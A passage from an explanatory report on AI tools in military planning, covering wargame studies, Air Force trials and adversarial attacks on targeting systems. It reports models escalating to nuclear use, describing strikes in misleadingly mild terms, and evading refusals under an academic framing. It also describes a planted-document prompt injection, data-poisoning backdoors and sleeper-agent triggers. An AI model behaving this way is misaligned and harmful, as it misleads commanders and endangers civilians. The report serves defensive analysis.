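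*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, averaging about 16 turns each. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

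Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These counts include every higher rung of the escalation ladder, including threats of a strategic strike, so they may overstate actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

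Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the gap. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 proposed several tactical nuclear strikes and called the move "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An officer who read only that description might not realise how extreme the proposal was.

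The test that most closely resembles the work of a planning adviser is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country that the model was advising and asked each question five times, with the options in random order. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

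The answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. These figures imply that two officers who put the same question to the same model would get different recommendations at least 29 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A headquarters could reduce this problem by asking each question several times and showing officers where the answers differ. Consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

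### Wording and the wish to please

Some changes in wording had large effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The country being advised mattered more, as the share across all models was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, which a good adviser should take into account.

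*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Its eight models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. Their escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent under a prompt about coercion and returned to 10.9 per cent under one about legal norms. A headquarters could therefore include the law and the limits set by the commander in the instructions that accompany every request. It would then have to test those instructions along with the model, because a careless edit could undo the benefit.

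Even the language of the question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two imaginary countries has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. After nine rounds of escalation, the model decides the tenth. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allies who share a platform could therefore get different advice on the same crisis. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine models answered when the question was a move in an academic game.

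None of these experiments tested flattery directly, although mentioning a nuclear strike may hint at what the user wants. A direct test would require few resources. Testers could give a model the same facts 200 times, stating in half of the requests that the commander prefers option A and in the other half that the commander prefers option B, and count how often the model recommends the preferred option. Until someone has run this test on the model in use, officers would be wise to leave the commander's preference out of their prompts.

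### The Air Force trials

The most useful evidence that software can help planners comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and a military team build planning tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft during operations, try them out. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

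| Trial | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

In DASH-2 the tools matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all the machine's options were viable. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The Pentagon's account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software as about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, because people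 under time pressure also produce plans that don't work.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 90 per cent were valid, 30 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to check those for a single problem. A tool that presents a few good options is therefore more useful than one that produces as many as possible.

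The DASH-3 result of 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for people is impressive, but the test conditions put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but only the people forgot any of it. The best tool's developers had also cleaned the data in advance.

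Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its errors, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Using them as a foundation seems sensible.

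The MASH trial linked three of these steps, using tools from different companies. The figure of five or six tasks comes from one captain's description in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Neither account gives the share of options that would have worked, nor does Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026), which covers a further trial reported in September.

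The Air Force judged whether a plan was workable given fuel, time, routes and weapons, a test that a plan to bomb the wrong building can pass. The wargame studies measured something else, so the Air Force results do not contradict them. It is also unclear how many of the tools were language models, since officials mostly call them algorithms or "microservices".

### From a game to a headquarters

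A model that chooses to bomb a hospital in a game will not necessarily give bad advice to a planning staff. The games give a model a short scenario, a list of options and the role of a government, whereas a real planner works with target folders, a commander's guidance and a legal adviser. The list of options can also distort the result. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. But some official uses resemble the games. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operations plans and test courses of action in simulated wars for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific.

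In the studies by Drinkall and Payne, the model's choice took effect at once and the next turn followed from it, whereas an adviser's proposal goes to a person who can reject it. This difference may partly explain why models in the benchmark, which asked for recommendations, chose nuclear use so rarely. Another reason is that counting games rather than decisions gives a higher rate. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's figures are still much higher than that.

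Officers would notice a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, but they may overlook what a plan leaves out, as they may with a target list. A model that never considers a concession, like the models in Payne's games, could give a commander three sound military plans and no diplomatic one. The infrared weapons in DASH-2 are a more ordinary case, which a specialist would catch if someone thought to ask one.

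None of these studies gave officers flawed plans written by a model and counted how many they caught. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, suggest useful measures for such a trial in Brazil's armed forces. Their design, which so far exists only on paper, would compare the software's options with those of experts and record how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its advice.

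Suppliers have released several newer models since these tests, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the model a headquarters uses today. But Shrivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' answers in crisis simulations changed when questions were reworded or repeated, and Jensen and colleagues found the same in 2026 with different models and questions. A headquarters should expect this problem in a new model until its own tests show otherwise.

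### Human players escalate too

Defenders of these tools can reply that people also escalate in wargames, so a model's aggression means little without a human comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives this some support. It compared six models with human participants over two rounds of geopolitical simulations, and both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The human increase was in the middle of the range, while Gemini and Claude shifted more and ChatGPT stayed relatively stable.

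In a 2024 wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested strategic reasoning rather than aggression. Average people scored 45 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 60 and human experts scored about 81. Current models would probably do better, but the gap between average people and experts shows that any claim that a model performs as well as a person should specify which people it was compared with.

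The wargame format may also make both people and models more aggressive. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the human suffering. If he is right, wargames would make both look more dangerous than they are in a real crisis.

Even if a model escalated as often as the average officer, using it widely could change the risk, because officers who would otherwise have disagreed may all receive the same aggressive advice.

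## How an adversary can mislead the tools

The mistakes described so far are accidental, but an enemy who knows that a headquarters relies on software will try to cause them, usually to hide weapons or to make the other side waste missiles. An enemy might even want a strike on civilians, because people would be outraged at the force that fired.

There are seven points between the warehouse and the officer's screen at which an enemy can interfere.

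| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Plywood, paint or heaters | Both sides do this in Ukraine |
| The sensor feed | A transmitter within range | Many cases at sea, including near Iran in 2026 |
| Open sources | Social media accounts and plausible pictures | False claims are common in war, but their effect on targeting tools is unknown |
| Documents that a language model reads | A document that the headquarters will load | Demonstrations on commercial software |
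| Training data | A way to add examples to a developer's collection | Laboratory experiments |
| The model | Control over its training, or access before delivery | Laboratory experiments |
| The supplier and network | A flaw in a connected program, or an insider's login | A US Army review found such flaws in a prototype |

The easier attacks at the top of the table are the only ones that armies are known to use. Attacks on data and models take more skill and access. A successful one would probably stay secret, so the lack of known wartime cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

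### Decoys and camouflage

An adversary can mislead the tools with decoys, without access to the software. *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, a BBC Monitoring report by Shevchenko, describes plywood copies of the M777 howitzer that cost Ukrainian volunteers $500 to $600 each. Two people can assemble one in three minutes without tools. Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each. One maker claims that a single copy has survived at least 14 hits, and 14 Lancets would cost about $490,000.

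A decoy can look like an excellent target to a headquarters. For some types of weapon in Ukraine, at least half of the items on the battlefield are decoys. If a detection model can't tell them from real weapons, about half or more of its flags for those types will be wrong, even if it makes no other errors.

Other sensors help to expose decoys, but both sides plan for this. One Russian firm sells decoys that give off engine heat or imitate the radio traffic of a group of soldiers. Ukrainian crews add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes teams that stay near fake Patriot systems and move the parts around, so that a drone watching for days sees normal activity. After a strike they tend to the wreckage, which makes the attacker more confident that it destroyed a real system. If analysts then file the footage as a confirmed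 Patriot, it may end up in the training data for the next model.

Camouflage has the opposite effect, because the headquarters sees nothing. Around the start of June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images a model learned from. A person can still recognise it easily. Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

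There is little evidence on how well the zebra stripes on Russian trucks work. A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media said they would not stop his side from burning the trucks, but he has an obvious reason to say so. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends partly on how the drone combines its ordinary camera with a thermal one. There is better evidence that simple disguises can defeat computer vision. Schuyler Moore of Central Command said in 2024 that many models had trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

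Making a detector more tolerant of unusual paint can endanger civilians. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. Loosening a model to catch striped trucks may also make it flag a brightly painted delivery van. A safer defence is to have analysts regularly search a random sample of images in which the software found nothing, because they would notice the stripes at once.

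### False signals

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with false ones (*spoofing*). Ships are especially exposed because they broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes the position from the ship's GPS receiver.

Humphreys explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that one spoofed signal corrupts both the position on the captain's screen and the position in the AIS report that everyone else receives. A headquarters that compared the two would find that they match.

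Crude spoofing is easy to notice. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026, vessels off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to sail towards the Strait of Hormuz in long straight lines, while others appeared to circle inland airports. Well-made false tracks are harder to spot. In February 2021, Automatic Identification System (AIS) data showed nine Swedish Navy vessels apparently on manoeuvres, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false (Global Fishing Watch, *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*). Engadget reports that researchers compared such tracks with other evidence. All the false data came from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions.

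Ships can also switch off AIS or transmit another ship's identity. On 21 April 2026 the maritime data company Windward counted 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). A tool that relied on AIS alone would have missed the other three-quarters. Some tankers in the area used the identity numbers of ships that had been scrapped years earlier.

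Software can look for impossible movements. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a free tool built for a small informal study, flags potential spoofing in AIS data. But such software will probably miss a false track if its movements are physically possible. A sensor that doesn't use satellite navigation, such as radar or a camera, is a stronger defence.

### A planted report that confirms a false signal

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a plausible tool that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite pictures and public social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. An enemy could fake both the communications and the posts.

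Suppose a region has 1,000 warehouses, of which 50 hold rockets. Analysts know from experience that a radio signal typical of rocket units comes from 60 per cent of the rocket warehouses and, by coincidence, from 3 per cent of the others. Local people post about soldiers arriving at night at half of the rocket warehouses and 5 per cent of the others.

A fusion tool that treats the signal and the post as independent calculates that both will appear at 15 real stores (50 × 0.6 × 0.5) and 1.4 ordinary warehouses (950 × 0.03 × 0.05). When both appear at a warehouse, it therefore reports a 91 per cent chance that the building holds rockets.

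Now the enemy chooses 19 ordinary warehouses, places a transmitter beside each one and has someone write a matching post. Both signs now appear at about 20 ordinary warehouses as well as the 15 real stores, so the true chance that a site with both signs is a real store is 42 per cent. The tool still displays 91 per cent, because nobody has adjusted it to allow for both sources having the same author. The post adds almost nothing, since the signal alone would have meant a 39 per cent chance.

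Labelling each item with its origin would help when three records copy one old database entry, but it doesn't help here because the signal really did come from a transmitter and the post from a social media account. Officers have to ask whether one enemy could have produced both, and how much effort that would have taken. They also need evidence that the enemy is unlikely to control. Suppose a drone flight finds signs of rockets at 80 per cent of real stores and 5 per cent of ordinary warehouses. If it finds them at a warehouse that already has the signal and the post, the chance that the warehouse is a real store rises from 42 to 92 per cent. This check fails if the enemy has also staged a scene for the drone, but staging one takes more people and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

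False reports also spread without any plan to mislead a fusion tool. By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot systems, and they claimed up to five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven by October. The Modern War Institute treats this as proof that the decoys worked, although governments also exaggerate their successes for other reasons. A tool that counted kills from official posts and videos would have shown that Ukraine had no Patriots left. But open sources also helped to correct the error, because Russian military bloggers noticed that the interceptors in one strike video seemed to be made of wood.

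### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the officer's request and the accompanying documents as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's instructions from the contents of a document. An attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in a document that someone else will ask the model to process. Security researchers call this *prompt injection* and have demonstrated it on many commercial chatbots and email assistants.

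An adversary can mislead an AI tool without breaking into anything. A force that expects to lose a command post, for example, could leave files there for the enemy to find. One of them might be a supply report with a line, invisible on the printed page, that instructs any AI model to leave one warehouse out of its summary. The headquarters would see a clear, well-written summary that omits the warehouse. Nobody would have a reason to question it, and the officer relying on it would make an error of omission.

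To block hidden instructions, software can remove text that a human reader could not see, and developers can train models to ignore commands inside documents, but new wording may still get through. Limiting what a model can do after it reads outside material is more reliable. If the model can only write a summary, a hidden instruction cannot make it change the target list or send a message. The summary may still be misleading, so someone should compare a sample of summaries with the originals. The attacker's main difficulty is that they usually can't see whether the attack worked.

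### Why screening poisoned data is not enough

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or consults, so that the model gives wrong outputs. An attacker might post mislabelled pictures where developers collect images, or bribe someone at a company that labels them. The most worrying result is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word or a mark painted on a vehicle.

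The obvious defence, inspecting each batch of data before using it, can fail. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch can pass even a good inspection and still create a backdoor later.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples. When Michael asked this copy an ordinary question, it never answered in German, so the poisoned data seemed harmless.

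Then they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. The copy trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the result depended on the clean data.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together. The model links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and an ordinary question doesn't involve a list. The clean examples contain the same task without any link to German, so the model learns to connect German with the name instead. A simple formula describes this:

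L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent.

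A test with an image classifier is closer to military use. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They then tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned, and the network misread 9.8 per cent of them. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Both before and after this addition, the network misread 0 to 4 with the patch almost every time, so an inspector who tested the patch on those digits would have found the poison. If the poisoned pictures had shown lorries, an inspector who tested the patch only on tanks would probably have approved the data.

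A low share of poisoned data does not guarantee safety. These experiments show that mixing a small collection of suspicious pictures with a large clean one can be the step that makes the poison work, although a developer might think it a sensible precaution. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data the developers used.

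The researchers tested the new effect only on two small language models and an even smaller image network, using poison they had made themselves. They did not test large models or training from scratch. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. A buyer should still test the finished model on the full mixture of data, as well as each batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks that identify the data's source before collections are combined, since such a mark could become a trigger, but they have not tested this.

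### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

An attacker who controls a model's training or can alter the model before delivery can install a backdoor directly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in tests and then act against their users when a certain condition arises, for example by nominating allied forces as targets. They report research suggesting this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people deliberately attack the model.

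The tool seems to work well until the trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one record out of 100,000, a test on 3,000 random records has only a 3 per cent chance of including it, so a tool that makes no other errors will probably pass. But an enemy who knows the trigger can put it on every vehicle in a convoy.

Testers can improve their chances of detecting a trigger by trying inputs that resemble possible ones. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model partly on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction that invited cheating. When given that instruction after training, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 15.7 per cent of unrelated questions. With a similar instruction, the figure was 9.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before training. Testers who tried a similar instruction would therefore have seen a warning sign without finding the exact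 trigger.

Running two models side by side, as a headquarters might when replacing one, also helps against poisoning if the models come from different developers, because one attacker is unlikely to control both. It helps less against poisoned data planted on the public internet, because both developers may have collected it.

### The Army's prototype network

An enemy who gets into the network may not need to deceive a model, because they could read the target list and move the targets. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 the defence company Anduril led work on a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other partners. On 5 September that year, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo that called for treating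 the platform as "very high risk".

Journalists obtained the memo and reported three main problems, which Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, sets out for Reuters:

- **Access:** any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
- **Logging:** the system kept no record of what users did, so the Army could not have traced someone who misused secret material.
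- **Unverified software:** the platform ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a complaint in the memo about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. The reports describe weaknesses but no break-in.

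The three problems make each other worse. One soldier's stolen login would have given a thief access to everything, and without a log, investigators could not have found out what the thief had seen. An enemy could also have got in through any one of the applications. If each of 40 applications had a 1 per cent chance of containing an enemy's code, the chance that at least one did would be 33 per cent.

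Anduril said the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns as a normal part of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone in early October that the Army had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials said the fixes allowed an exercise on 15 September to go ahead on time, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

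These replies are fairly persuasive. Reviewers are supposed to find faults in a prototype, and this review apparently did so without delaying the programme. But the Army did not say in these statements what it had fixed, and fixing code is easier than deciding what each of thousands of users should be allowed to see.

By the summer of 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that each application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that the Army has excluded suppliers who could not meet its requirements. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it. This defence is useful because it doesn't require knowing the flaw in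 advance. However, an enemy who can make a legitimate application look suspicious could use the same mechanism to disable it.

An Army evaluation of an exercise in early 2026 left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by 2032, and in October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the platform, beginning with I Corps in the Pacific (DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026)). An Army official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues that the greatest risk is "not moving fast enough". DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, asks in its *2025 Annual Report* for significant and sustained investment so that it can imitate enemies who use AI.

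Honest suppliers also introduce security faults in updates. In May 2025 Palantir changed how users of one of its applications could share files. On some installations, images uploaded after the change lacked proper security markings, and the company discovered this only on 1 October (NIST's *CVE-2025-62487 Detail*). The case shows that an access-control fault can last for nearly five months in a mature product, though the record does not connect this fault with the Army's prototype.

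The simplest defence against a compromised network is to be able to work without it. Some soldiers in the 2026 exercise kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. As a precaution, a headquarters would do well to keep offline records, such as a printed no-strike list that nobody can alter remotely.

### The dilemma of open sources

Since the Minab strike, Maven has used more public information to find civilian buildings. But an enemy can add misleading information to any public source that the software reads.

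An enemy can post false information to make a military target look civilian or a civilian site look military. It can protect a missile store, which is a lawful target, by creating a website for a nonexistent school at the same address. It can also post that a real clinic is full of rockets, which may get patients killed. A headquarters that ignored public sources would be safe from both lies, but it would lose the evidence that could have saved the children in Minab.

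A reasonable compromise is to require less evidence to pause a strike than to carry one out. A public source suggesting that a building is civilian should be enough to pause a strike until someone has checked, but striking a building because a public source suggests it is military should always require further evidence that the enemy could not easily have planted. This is consistent with Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or a home is not in military use.

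The enemy will exploit this rule. If they invent 200 schools and each takes half an hour to check, they can use up 100 hours of staff time for very little money, and the drone flights would cost much more. Staff who find that most of the schools are fake may also start to dismiss the real ones. Checking the age of the evidence helps, because a website with years of archived pages and pictures from many people is much harder to fake than one that appeared last week. But a new website can only be a reason to look more closely, never a reason to strike, because a village clinic that opened last month will also have only recent evidence.

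## Who answers for a strike that AI helped to plan

Suppose an enemy's trick or an old record misled the headquarters. Software ranked the warehouse first on its list, an officer approved the strike, and the bomb killed a grocer and four customers. Courts, military superiors and the public would each apply a different test to decide who is to blame, so a state can be in breach of the law even if nobody committed a crime.

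### Five kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who answers | What someone has to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke a rule that binds it | Reparation to the victims |
| Individual criminal liability | A person | A serious violation and a guilty state of mind | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
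| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | Neglect of a duty | Reprimand, loss of rank or court martial |
| Political duty to explain | Ministers and senior commanders | Only that the deaths occurred | Published findings, resignations, new rules |

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state owes full reparation if its forces broke the law, even if no one can establish whether the mistake came from an analyst, a general or a program.

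Criminal liability is much harder to establish, and lawyers disagree about the state of mind it requires. In *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for the legal website Just Security, Orenstein (2026) reads the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, as requiring intent and knowledge. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accept recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The American military generally uses the narrower test, which requires a deliberate act.

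Command responsibility makes a commander liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Orenstein writes that the superior must also have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, the Statute requires only that they knew or should have known.

The bar is lower under American military law. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the US armed forces, punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit civilians.

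### The reasonable commander

Courts must judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had believed Soviet troops were about to pursue his army. They never came, but the judges accepted that the danger had looked real to him.

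Under the modern standard, a commander must act on an honest belief and must also have looked for the information that a reasonable person in the same position would have sought. If last night's drone video shows rockets in the warehouse and the enemy removes them an hour before the strike, the commander has probably acted reasonably. If the newest picture is eight years old and a drone was available, the commander probably has not. In the American view, as Orenstein explains it, a reasonable belief held in good faith satisfies the duty of distinction, while a sincere but careless belief does not, although it may reduce the person's blame.

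What is reasonable also depends on rank. A captain with two minutes to decide cannot order new satellite pictures of a whole town, but the general who chose the date of the attack could have ordered them a month earlier. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can therefore extend to the highest levels of command.

### Relying on an untested tool

A commander may normally rely on a trained analyst's report without redoing the work, because the analyst's training and record give grounds for trust. An untested tool offers no such grounds, so the commander can reasonably rely on its recommendation only if something else supports it, such as a recent image that an officer has examined. A test in another theatre or for another task gives only weak support, as it would in any assurance case.

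A commander can't apply this standard without knowing what testers found. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the Danish armed forces, recommends giving commanders the information about a system's training, testing and risks that they need to meet their legal duty. If an official tells a commander that a tool passed its tests when it did not, the commander may have a good excuse that the official lacks.

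The case for using an untested program also depends on its purpose. It can be reasonable to use one that only searches for signs that a target is civilian. A false alarm takes up time, and if the program misses a school, the staff are no worse off than they would be without it, provided they do not check less because of it. Using an untested program to select the targets is much harder to justify.

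Failing to use software can also be unreasonable. If a one-minute search of public listings could reveal a school, a court might count that search among the feasible steps for verifying a target. As such tools become cheaper and more reliable, the duty to verify targets could come to require them.

### The accountability gap

In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), the researcher Khyati Singh imagines software that mistakes a hospital for a command centre. The commander accepted the recommendation in a hurry, the analyst could not see the data behind it, and the engineer wrote the program long before. Singh concludes that existing law leaves an accountability void. The argument can be set out in five steps:

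1. A person is responsible for a wrongful strike only if that person knew what was wrong and could have prevented it.
2. The commander could have prevented the strike but did not know the recommendation was wrong.
3. The engineer knew how the software could fail but could not prevent the strike.
4. Nobody else had both the knowledge and the control.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The first premise is too strict. It fits intentional crimes fairly well, but dereliction of duty covers what people ought to have known, and recklessness covers risks they knew about without being sure of the outcome. State responsibility doesn't require one person to have had both the knowledge and the control.

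The second premise may be true of a particular commander, but ignorance excuses only a commander who took the steps the law requires. An officer who never asked how old the picture was cannot use ignorance of its age as an excuse. An officer who asked and received a false answer has a much better excuse.

Engineers usually know less and control more than the third premise assumes. They may know that a detector does badly in snow, but they rarely know that it has mislabelled a particular hospital. They do control what the screen shows, what warnings appear and what they tell the buyer.

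The fourth premise leaves out most of the headquarters and everyone above it, including the people who decided to buy the tool, accepted the test results and set the number of targets for the first day. They may know things about the whole list that no reviewer can learn from a single entry. Suppose each of 1,000 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Each reviewer sees a target that is 99 per cent likely to be correct, but the chance that the list contains at least one wrong entry is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent.

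Knowing that figure does not by itself make a leader reckless, because every large campaign will include some errors. The risk must also be unjustified, which depends on how much work it would have taken to reduce it. At half an hour per entry, checking the whole list would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of the ten wrong entries if the check found them all. A leader who had those hours available and refused to use them on the check would be hard to defend.

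The argument therefore fails as a general claim about the law, but it identifies two real problems. First, many people may each make a mistake too minor to punish, although together the mistakes kill a hundred people. Second, everyone may have acted reasonably and still have been wrong. The state may then have broken no rule, at least in the American view, and the victims' families may get only a voluntary payment. Neither problem began with AI, but a tool that divides one decision among more people makes the first more common.

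Singh also warns against placing the whole burden on the final operator, who may have had neither the time nor the information to object. Starting with whoever decided how much time the operator had would be fairer and more useful for preventing the next mistake, even though the operator is easier to blame because their name is in the log.

### Applying the tests to Minab

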